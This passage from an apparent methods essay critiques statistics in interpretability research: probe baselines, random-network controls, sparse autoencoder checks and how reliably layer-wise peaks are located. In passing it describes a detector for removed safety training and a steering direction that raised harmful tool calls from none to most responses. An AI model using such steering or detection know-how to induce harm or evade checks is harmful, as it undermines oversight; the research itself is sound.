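| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

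The linear probe and the large non-linear one are almost equally accurate, but the non-linear one can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy of 97.3 is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A smaller hidden layer removed much of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the order of two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to read close to the input, which gives first-layer probes an advantage that has little to do with grammar.

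The random-label control works only when something in the inputs recurs, because a probe can memorise labels only for words it was trained on. Whole requests to a chat model rarely recur, so someone probing for refusal would have to assign the random labels to something that does, such as the request's topic. The result would then show only whether the probe could have memorised topics.

The subtraction is also hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but argues that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically, one probe had a selectivity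 of −0.7. The score was negative because the control task was easier, so it doesn't mean that ELMo contained no information about grammar.

Another objection is to the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so it must depend on the activations too. Hewitt and Liang's own results also suggest this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores for the linear probe of 71.2 on ELMo's first layer, 65.2 on its second and 75.7 on an untrained network that processes ELMo's word embeddings. But here the untrained network made memorising easier. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe memorised words, but the probe may have found some other shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still recommends control tasks,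 therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe makes the message longer, so the score penalises complexity directly and researchers do not have to tune the probe for selectivity.

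### Networks with random weights

Randomising a network's weights is a check that predates most of the methods it is now used to test. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which are images that mark the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision. They showed that the maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights have been randomised, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts. Randomising the weights removes everything the network learned, so a map that still looks plausible afterwards cannot be good evidence of what the network learned. *Dead Salmons* lists similar results for most later methods, including some that rely on interventions.

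The paper also turns the check into a formal test. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on many randomised copies of the network, then applies the permutation-test formula with these copies in place of the shuffles. The paper tries this on three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each.

The sentiment task used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on randomised BERTs. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 randomised networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference. Averaging the activations over each sentence probably helped the randomised networks too, because it mostly preserves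 which words the sentence contains.

The trained BERT did better on parts of speech, with 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only ones that beat the randomised networks. Even these layers beat the randomised networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The evidence for the middle layers is also weaker than it could be, because 100 randomised networks are too few for any layer to pass a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers.

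The last task repeated a well-known experiment on whether language models have a map of the world. The probe predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, on the tokens of the place's name. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. This time the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them had random weights.

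The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the output of the random layers still gave about 0.38. Pythia's early trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among the randomised networks. So the trained layers add something to what the embeddings provide, but a researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited the trained layers with the probe's entire R².

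The 0.45 is also partly a product of training, because Pythia learned its embeddings in training. Randomising a network but keeping its embeddings tests whether the layers contribute, while randomising everything tests whether training does. The sentiment and coordinate results are therefore evidence about different things, even though both use "random networks" for comparison.

Researchers can also randomise one block of layers to see whether that block matters, or use checkpoints saved during training to see when a property becomes readable. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This is a good test of claims about single neurons, because it mixes every neuron with all the others. It is useless for testing linear decodability, because an ordinary linear probe can learn weights rotated to match. None of these comparisons requires retraining the language model, and 20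 random versions are enough for a single test to reach p < 0.05.

### What does it mean to match a random network?

An obvious objection is that random networks, like the untrained BERT, preserve much of what is in their input. Suppose a layer did nothing except multiply its input x by a random square matrix W. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so any probe with weights w that works on x has an exact counterpart on Wx:

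w·x = (wW⁻¹)·(Wx)

The random layer changes the format of the information without destroying any. Real layers are not linear and lose some of it, but a transformer also carries its input forward in the residual stream, so the small fall in R² from 0.45 to 0.38 is about what one would expect.

If a trained network only matches random ones on these tests, it may still contain the information and use it, contrary to one common reading of the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the layers that failed its part-of-speech test still contain part-of-speech information, much of which the probe could have read from the embeddings. A trained network may also use information that random networks preserve. For example, a chat model may well refuse a request because of a single word that any random network would also have preserved.

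The objection doesn't justify claiming that the model has learned to represent sentiment on the basis of the probe's accuracy alone. If networks that have learned nothing give the same accuracy, the accuracy isn't evidence of learning, though there may be other evidence. On ELMo's second layer, for example, a linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6 per cent accurate, barely above the 96.3 per cent for the untrained network, so accuracy gives little evidence that ELMo had learned about parts of speech by that layer. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer had less access to word identity, and so must have relied on something that ELMo had computed from context.

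Giving the probe less training data can also separate the two. Hewitt and Liang cite experiments by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones when the probe had a large training set, but did clearly worse when it had a smaller one. A probe needs at least one example of every word to memorise the labels, but it can learn a general noun-or-verb direction from a few sentences. It is even better to use a target that can't be determined from the word alone, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

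### A model that does not show the behaviour

Randomised networks are a weak comparison for claims about a model's behaviour, because any competent language model represents a lot of information about a prompt, and some of that information will predict how another model responds.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore used a second trained model as its baseline. Its probe for clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866 at the best layer. The study trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses, and got 0.72. The small model's activations cannot contain the large model's decision, but they can carry information about whether a prompt is ambiguous, and ambiguous prompts invite clarifying questions.

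Measured from 0.5, about 60 per cent of the large model's apparent signal could therefore be obtained from a model that took no part in the decision. The remaining gap of 14 points is harder to interpret because, as the study acknowledges, the 70B model may encode the prompt in more detail. In that case, some of the gap would reflect the prompt rather than the decision. The estimates are also rough, since with 100 prompts each accuracy has a margin of error of around 7 to 9 points. A model of similar size that responds differently to the same prompts would make a stricter baseline.

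An intervention gave stronger evidence than any baseline could. The study found a direction for clarifying questions with the method Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction, and removed it from every layer. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. As a null model, the study removed a random direction instead, which left the counts at 19 and 23. This still changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers in each half, which made it a harder control to beat than an intervention that does nothing.

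### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

With a probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that search a model's activations for features without being told which. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so an autoencoder looks for directions instead, and approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of them:

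x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active on the current token. There are many more features than activations, but training keeps nearly every z at zero on any one token. Researchers hope each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal terms or DNA sequences.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually automate the inspection. A language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the feature's interpretability score measures how often those predictions are correct.

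Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the transformer having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained models but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred, so repeated tokens no longer shared an embedding.

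In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored lower. High scores seem to require a consistent vector for each word, but not a network that has learned to use it.

The features themselves were different, although the usual scores did not reflect this. In the randomised networks, many were active on a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Such features are easy to describe accurately, so their scores are justified. One feature of the trained network, by contrast, covered phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured the difference by how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones.

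Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts line up with rare words. A knight fork in chess has no corresponding word in the input, so a random network has no such signal to pass on. This fits the results for probes, where random networks also did best on properties that can be predicted from the words themselves.

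### Later tests of the same scores

These results are best read as a criticism of the scores. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and two follow-ups from 2026 help show where the difference is.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether features recur when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had one pointing in nearly the same direction. About half the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth recurred in no more than 5 per cent. On a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer features recurred reliably, although many still had high interpretability scores. Recurrence therefore distinguished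 the trained network from the random one, while interpretability scores did not.

A feature's recurrence across runs is informative only if the runs are independent. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined a type of autoencoder whose inventors had reported unusually stable features, and traced the stability to identical starting values in every run.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the weights that decide when a feature is active stayed random. A third let the feature directions change, but kept their cosine similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or above. For Gemma 2 2B, the abstract reports interpretability scores of 0.87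 for the baselines and 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of whether editing features changes one fact without changing others, it reports 0.73 for the baselines and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders.

These numbers are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they appear, because the closest matches came mostly from the looser version. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a substantial learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With completely frozen random directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders at comparable settings, so training does improve the features. But because random directions can score about 0.6, an editing score of 0.6 on its own is no evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

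Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions but still explained 71 per cent of the variance in the data.

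## When is a peak in a layer-wise plot real?

A good baseline can show that a probe detects something the network has learned. Researchers also use layer-wise plots to claim where the network stores it. For the refusal probe that peaked at layer 14, a researcher might write that refusal is most readable at layer 14, and then choose that layer for steering or monitoring. That statement contains three claims, which need different tests.

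| Claim | What would make it false | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Some layer carries signal | No layer's activations are related to the labels | Compare the highest score with the highest scores from shuffled labels |
| Some layers carry more signal than others | All layers are equally good, and the differences are noise | Compare layers on the same items, correcting for the number of comparisons |
| The peak is at layer 14 | Another layer is just as good or better | Find every layer that the data cannot rule out as the best |

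The largest-score permutation test is enough to show that some layer carries signal, but not which layer is best, because a flat line at 0.70 passes the test as easily as a sharp peak.

### Thirty-two equally good layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe's true accuracy is 0.70 at every one of them. (True accuracy here means accuracy on an unlimited supply of new items.) A researcher scores each layer on 200 items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in a measured score, is

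√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 2.07 standard errors above the truth on average:

0.70 + 2.07 × 0.0324 ≈ 0.767

The lowest would average about 0.633, so the plot would show a spread of 13 percentage points in a network whose layers do not differ.

The best score exceeds the true accuracy by 6.7 points because of selection bias. Each layer's score is an unbiased estimate of that layer's accuracy, but the researcher reports the score that noise raised the most. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this. The 95 per cent interval around 0.767 runs from about 0.71 to 0.83, which excludes the true value of 0.70. In more than half of such studies, the best layer's interval would lie entirely above 0.70.

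Four times as many items would halve the excess. The number of candidates has a smaller effect. With 80 layers, the excess would be about 8 points. A researcher who tries 32 layers, five token positions and three probe settings is choosing among 480 scores. If the errors were independent, the best score would be almost 10 points too high.

### Why noise can look like a smooth hump

In practice, errors at different layers are correlated. Researchers normally score all layers on the same test items, so a sample with many easy items raises the whole curve. Neighbouring layers also share most of the residual stream, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes.

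Correlated errors make selection bias smaller. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the 6.7 points become 3.0, because most of the error moves all layers up or down together and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

Noise in the scores is usually more strongly correlated between neighbouring layers than between distant ones. If the sampled items happen to raise layer 14's score, they probably also raise the scores of layers 13 and 15, and those of layers 12 and 16 to a lesser degree. Noise in a transformer can therefore easily produce a smooth hump instead of isolated spikes, so the smoothness of a peak doesn't show that it is real.

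The best check is to repeat the measurement on new test items, since a peak caused by noise will move or disappear. Retraining the probe with a different random seed is a much weaker check if the test items stay the same, because any sampling error from those items remains.

### Using the same data twice

Choosing a layer and reporting its score from the same items uses the data twice, so the noise that influenced the choice also influences the score. Many analyses make several choices this way.

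*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a tool for checking whether someone has removed a model's safety training. Its main measure uses 16 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a harmless counterpart, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. At each layer between 40 and 80 per cent of the model's depth, the tool computes a direction from the two groups' average activations, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, and measures how many standard deviations apart the groups are along it. It then keeps the layer with the largest separation. The same 16 pairs determine the direction, the layer and the score.

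Fitting the direction can produce a separation even when the prompts don't differ. Suppose a layer has 100 activations that are independent noise, with no difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The averages of two groups of 16 prompts will still differ by about √(2 × 100/16) ≈ 3.5 standard deviations by chance. Along the direction that joins those averages, the same prompts will be about 3.5 standard deviations apart, although new prompts would show no separation on average. Messenger's tool classifies a model as intact if it scores above 3.5. Real activations are strongly correlated, so the problem is smaller than in this example, and two models without safety training scored below 0.7. But the score still partly measures how well a direction can fit 16 pairs of prompts.

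Messenger computed bootstrap intervals by drawing 16 pairs at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score. It did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the scores as the interval. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an estimated separation of 8.37, which was above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to choosing the direction that best separates the sample, and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval. Four instruction-tuned models whose original scores pass the 3.5 threshold would then fall below it.

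This explanation is probably incomplete, because two base models scored below their intervals. One scored 0.69, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.70. Drawing 16 pairs with replacement gives only about 10 different pairs, and fewer different pairs are easier to separate if the analysis refits the direction on each draw. This could push the intervals up for models with little real separation. Whatever the cause, an interval that excludes its own estimate should not be read as an ordinary 95 per cent range.

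### Choosing on one split and scoring on another

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose the layer on one set of items and score it on another. In the 32-layer example, the layer that scored highest on the first set would average 0.70 on the second, because the chance variation that raised its first score would not carry over.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure. It trains probes at every sampled layer, selects one layer on validation data and evaluates it once on a separate test set. It repeats the selection for every model, dataset and random seed. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) had less data to spare, so it chose its layer by the probe's performance on the training data and left the validation data unused. This may favour a layer where the probe overfits, but it does not inflate the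 final score. The choice also had to leave several later layers to intervene on. In Qwen3-4B, the study probed layer 18 and intervened on layers 19 to 22. A layer that scores near the peak is good enough for a practical purpose like this.

A separate test set does not make the choice of layer more reliable, as Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) make clear about their own work in *PRISM*. They looked for directions that make language models more or less likely to propose harmful tool calls, such as one that filters out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They divided their scenarios into four sets: 35 to fit the directions, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength of the intervention and 40 to test the result. They kept related scenarios in the same set.

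For Qwen3.5-9B, a probe at layer 18 predicted harmful calls with a balanced accuracy of 96.9 per cent, the highest of the 32 layers. The model gave 2,560 responses to the 16 scenarios, but only two contained a harmful call, and both came from the same family of related scenarios. Balanced accuracy gives those two responses as much weight as the other 2,558 together, so misclassifying one of them would have lowered the score by about 25 points. When Bonás and colleagues resampled the families, 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained no harmful call, so balanced accuracy was undefined for them. They warn that their intervals describe individual layers and do not account for choosing the best one. The data are therefore very weak evidence that harmful calls are most predictable at layer 18.

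The intervention result is much more secure. Adding the direction at layer 18 raised harmful calls from none of 800 responses to 609 of 796, on scenarios not used to choose the layer. A poor choice of layer could have weakened this effect but could not have produced it. The interval around the effect treats layer 18 as fixed. If another team repeated the whole procedure with new scenarios, it might choose a different layer, and its result could differ by more than the interval suggests.

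### Which layers could be the best?

To measure how uncertain a peak's location is, a researcher can bootstrap the whole selection by repeatedly resampling the test items with replacement, scoring every layer on each sample, and recording which layer scores highest. If layer 14 scores highest in 950 of 1,000 samples, its lead is probably not an accident of a few items. If the top-scoring layer varies from 9 to 22, the plot has no well-defined peak. Related items have to be resampled together. Rescoring alone leaves out the randomness in training the probes, so a full bootstrap also retrains them for each sample.

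Brain researchers apply the same approach to times instead of layers. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography*, for instance, reports bootstrap intervals for when a signal peaks and for the delay between two peaks.

The share of resamples a layer wins is not the probability that it is truly the best layer. Every resample is drawn from the observed data, so when several layers are equally good, the one that happened to score highest in that data will win more than an equal share of the resamples.

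A method from Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, comes with a guarantee. The winner's curse is their name for selection bias in the best of several candidates. Bonferroni would correct for it by widening the winner's interval as if all 32 layers were serious contenders. Zrnic and Fithian's correction mostly counts the layers that scored close to the winner. In its simpler form, the lower end of the interval is at a distance r below the winner's score, where r satisfies

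Σⱼ S( max{ r, (gapⱼ − r)/3 } ) = 0.05

Here gapⱼ is how far layer j scored below the winner, and S(r) is the probability that a layer's measured score misses its true value by more than r. A layer close to the winner contributes S(r), as in a Bonferroni correction. For a layer far below, the second term in the brackets is larger than r, so S is close to zero. The sum therefore depends on the layers close to the winner, and if there are none, the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. A similar equation gives the upper end, which is never further from the winner's score than the lower end is, because selection biases that score upwards.

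The same calculation gives the set of layers that could be the best, which is every layer whose score is within 2r of the highest score. This set includes the truly best layer with probability at least 95 per cent, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

In the example with 32 equal layers, all are close contenders, so r has its Bonferroni value of 3.16 standard errors, or about 0.102. If the best layer scores 0.767, its interval runs from 0.665 to 0.869 and now includes 0.70. Any layer that scored above 0.562 stays in the set. That will usually be all 32 layers, in which case the data do not locate a peak.

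If a test uses 2,000 items, and six layers score near the top while the other 26 score at least 20 points lower, r falls to 2.64 standard errors, or 0.027, because the 26 weaker layers contribute almost nothing to it. The researcher can rule those layers out, but cannot choose between the winner and any layer less than 5.4 points below it.

Some studies use a more informal range. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a one-sigma range of layers around each peak for five properties of Qwen3-1.7B's answers. For one property, whether the model answered correctly, measured only on obscure questions, the range covers nearly the whole network, and the paper states that the peak is not a claim about depth. One standard error is a lenient criterion for a peak, because in the 32-layer example with independent errors, only about five of the 32 equally good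 layers would be within one standard error of the top-scoring layer. A narrow range is therefore weak evidence for a precise location, although a wide one is good evidence against it.

### Comparing two layers on the same items

Zrnic and Fithian's set is often larger than necessary for layers, because r includes the error that all layers share. That error cancels when the researcher takes the difference between two layers on the same items.

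Suppose a probe on layer 14 classifies 150 of 200 items correctly and a probe on layer 20 classifies 142, a difference of 4 percentage points. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the intervals overlap heavily. If the scores came from separate sets of items, the difference would have a standard error of 4.4 points and would mean little. But suppose both probes were tested on the same items and disagree on only 12, with the layer 14 probe right on 10 of them. The 188 items on which they agree don't help show which is better. The standard error of the difference is now only 1.7 points, and if the layers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

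Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor reason to call two layers equal. But the 4 per cent figure is valid only if the researcher planned to compare layers 14 and 20 before seeing the scores. If the researcher picked them from the plot, there were 496 possible pairs to choose from, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.0001.

Comparing groups of layers avoids most of this problem. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), a study of how language models retrieve facts, fixed a set of earlier layers and a set of later ones for each model before testing on new countries. This replaced hundreds of possible comparisons with one. The study resampled its 24 pairs of countries 2,000 times and used the same resamples for both sets when estimating the difference between them, so that errors common to both could cancel. It also reloaded the models and repeated the measurements,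 but rightly did not count the repeats as extra samples, since they used the same countries.

### When many layers are nearly perfect

An easy task makes the location of a peak especially unreliable. Suppose ten layers each have a true accuracy of 99 per cent. On 100 test items, each layer has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect score, so three or four will typically tie at 100 per cent. The reported peak then depends on how the software breaks ties, and many programs return the lowest layer.

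Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, ran into this with a probe for morally loaded wording. Its data consisted of 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". By the middle of training, many of the 32 layers of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, had accuracies close to 1.0, and the best layer changed with the probe's random seed. An appendix compares the best probing layers with the layers where an intervention had the largest effect on the model's output:

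| Point in training | Best layer for probing | Layer with the largest causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 19 | 5 |
| End | 10 | 0 |

The last row is weak evidence that the model stores moral information in its middle layers and uses it in its first. The appendix suggests this reading but rightly calls the analysis uncontrolled and exploratory. Many layers have almost the same score as layer 10, so the distance of ten layers has no precise meaning. The interventions also lacked a control to show that their effects were specific to moral content. In the first row, the average causal effect was 0.01, compared with 7.95 at the end of training, so the peak at layer 5 is hardly evidence of anything. The scores support little more than Reblitz-Richardson's description of the probing peak as "mid-network".

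A harder task helps more than extra items do. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. These pairs were much harder for probes on a smaller OLMo model with 16 layers. Once the model had learned the distinction, the best layer stayed between 8 and 10 for the rest of the early training run. This is better evidence for a peak in the middle of the network, although the checkpoints' results share some sampling error because every checkpoint was tested on sentences from the same 200 pairs. After the full training run, the best layer was 7.

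Another option is to replace accuracy with a measure that has no ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60 per cent. Late layers required 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, mostly because their activations are about eight times larger, so the same noise disturbs them less. After rescaling to account for this, the ratio was about 2. A bootstrap could not have revealed the problem, because the trend would appear in every resample. Before comparing layers, researchers need to check that a score means the same thing at each one.

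### Reporting a band instead of a peak

The data often support a claim about a range of layers much better than a claim about any single layer. *SpanUQ* (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for uncertainty about passages in its own answers. The five best layers, all between 21 and 26, had AUROCs of 0.893 to 0.897. The early layers scored 0.832 to 0.862 and the last few 0.870 to 0.882. Layer 24 came first by 0.003, which is too small a lead to interpret. The differences between the middle layers and those at either end are about 10 times larger and form a more plausible pattern. But the paper's statement that uncertainty information is "concentrated" in the mid-to-late layers is too strong, because a probe on an early layer already reaches 0.83.

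*SpanUQ* also found that combining layers 22, 24 and 26 worked slightly better than combining layers 19, 29 and 39, and took this as a sign that the signal is coherent within the peak zone. A simpler explanation is that the first group comes from the top of the curve, while the second includes one of the weak final layers. A fair test would compare groups of neighbouring and distant layers whose individual scores are equal.

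Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, give another reason to look beyond the peak. They used probes that measure how far apart two words are in a model's representation of a sentence's grammar. One analysis took the distance between "what" and the person eating in three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
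- What did she think he ate?

Chen and Chin measured how much the distance changed from the "see" question to each of the others. The two changes peaked at different layers in all 13 models. A study that reported only peaks would have to describe the two changes at different layers, or pick a layer that suited one of them. Chen and Chin call peak-only reporting "opportunistic".

The two effects peaked at the same layer in 0 of 13 models, but this does not prove that they are strongest at different depths. If every model had 32 layers and each peak fell at a random layer, there would be no match in any of the 13 models about two times in three. The result is a good argument against relying on peaks, but it does not show where each effect is strongest.

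Chen and Chin instead reported the share of layers with a significant effect in the predicted direction, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. For the "think" question, the median share across models was 94 per cent and the lowest was 63 per cent. This summary does not depend on one layer standing out by chance, but it does depend on sample size, because even a trivial effect becomes significant with enough items. Also, 30 significant layers are not 30 independent confirmations.

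For their activation patching experiments, where effects were more local, Chen and Chin used a band of three layers: a central layer and its immediate neighbours. They chose the central layer from the probing results, so noise in the patching results could not affect the choice. They then reported the largest significant patching effect within the band. Choosing among three layers brings back a little selection bias, but far less than searching the whole network would.

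Larger samples reduce both the noise and the selection bias. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested probes on 36,000 items per dataset. At that size, the standard error in the 32-layer example would be 0.0024, and the best layer's score would be only half a point too high. They chose the layer for their single-layer probe separately for each random seed. If several layers are about equally good, however, a larger sample will still show a band of layers rather than a single peak.

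### Where does an effect begin?

Researchers also use layer-wise plots to say where a property first appears, often by naming the first layer with a significant result. Neuroscientists have long made the equivalent claim about time. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record a signal at hundreds of moments after a person sees or hears something, and researchers want to know when the brain's responses to two stimuli begin to differ.

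A popular method is the cluster-based permutation test. It joins neighbouring time points that pass a threshold into clusters, adds up the test statistics within each cluster, and compares the total with the largest totals from shuffled data. This detects long, weak effects well, but each cluster gets only one p-value. Sassenhagen and Draschkow warned in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data* (2019) that researchers were reading too much precision into such results. A significant cluster from 180 to 340 milliseconds is evidence that the two conditions differ, but not that the difference starts at 180, because the edge of the cluster may include noise or leave out a weak part of the effect. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* accordingly advises researchers to report a significant difference between the conditions rather than a significant cluster between two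 times.

The first significant moment can be far from an effect's true onset. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated an effect that began at 160 milliseconds, with 50 trials in each condition. The first significant moment was typically 34 milliseconds late with the cluster test and 44 milliseconds late with the largest-score test. An effect that builds up gradually is hard to detect at first, so tests tend to find it late. With the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the typical delay was only 22 milliseconds, but the estimate was too early in 32 per cent of runs. Strong effects later in the recording make that correction more permissive everywhere, so more noise counts as significant before the real onset.

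In simulations, Rousselet found that the cluster test estimated the onset too early in 0.3 per cent of runs. Sassenhagen and Draschkow had found this in more than 20 per cent, perhaps because they used noise from a real recording and many electrodes. The typical estimate was late in both studies.

The first layer at which a probe scores significantly above chance depends on the size of the test set. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.50 at layer 0 and rises by 0.01 with each layer. With 200 test items and a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers, a score must exceed about 0.604 to be significant, and layer 11 is the first layer whose true accuracy exceeds that. With 20,000 items, the threshold falls to 0.510, and the first such layer is layer 2. The network is the same in both cases, so it would be wrong to conclude from the smaller test that the property emerges at layer 11.

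Rousselet points to a more basic problem, which remains even when every moment has its own corrected p-value. Saying that an effect begins at a certain point implies that it was absent before, but a non-significant result does not establish absence. The difference between a non-significant layer and a significant one may also be tiny. An analysis of onset should therefore estimate the change between them. In Rousselet's simulations, an algorithm that detects abrupt changes in the whole curve had the smallest average error of the six methods, though it was still typically 24 milliseconds late. Rousselet then resampled both participants and trials to put an interval around the onset.

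It is often simpler to choose an accuracy in advance, such as 0.60, and estimate the first layer where a probe reaches it. To show how uncertain that estimate is, the researcher can bootstrap over groups of related items, retraining the probes and repeating the later steps on each resample. Unlike the first layer with a statistically significant result, the layer being estimated does not depend on how much data the researcher collects.

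## How small a p-value and how large an effect should count?

A threshold of p < 0.05 is standard in fields where every extra participant or patient costs money. Bogdan argues that interpretability researchers have little reason to settle for it. Running a model on more prompts is usually cheap, so a researcher who gets p = 0.02 can aim for p < 0.001 by collecting more data, which should lower the p-value if the effect is real.

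This advice depends on statistical power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Psychologists commonly aim for 80 per cent. The table shows where the p-values of a standard two-sided test fall when there is no effect, and when there is an effect that the study has 80 per cent power to detect at a significance threshold of 0.05.

| p-value | No effect | Real effect | Ratio |
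|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 95% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 4% | 21% | 5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.9% | 28% | 31 |
| Below 0.001 | 0.1% | 31% | about 310 |

About three quarters of the significant results from real effects have p-values below 0.01, and two fifths have p-values below 0.001. A paper whose significant p-values mostly lie between 0.01 and 0.05 should therefore make a reader suspicious. Either its studies had low power and reached significance by luck, or some of the effects are not real.

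Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 while keeping 80 per cent power takes about 2.2 times as many independent prompts. Most probing studies can go from 1,000 prompts to 2,200 without much difficulty. But independent examples are sometimes scarce even when computing power is plentiful, as harmful calls were for Bonás and colleagues.

### Where the replication rates come from

Bogdan supports the advice with replication rates from psychology, where 74 per cent of findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, compared with 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. The figures match those in *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 103 findings from four large replication projects.

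The source differs slightly from the summary. Only 64 of the findings came from psychology projects, while 18 came from experimental economics and 21 from social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. The weaker group included all findings with p-values above 0.005. Three projects counted a replication as successful if it was significant at 0.05 in the original direction. The fourth, which had much larger samples, required p < 0.0001.

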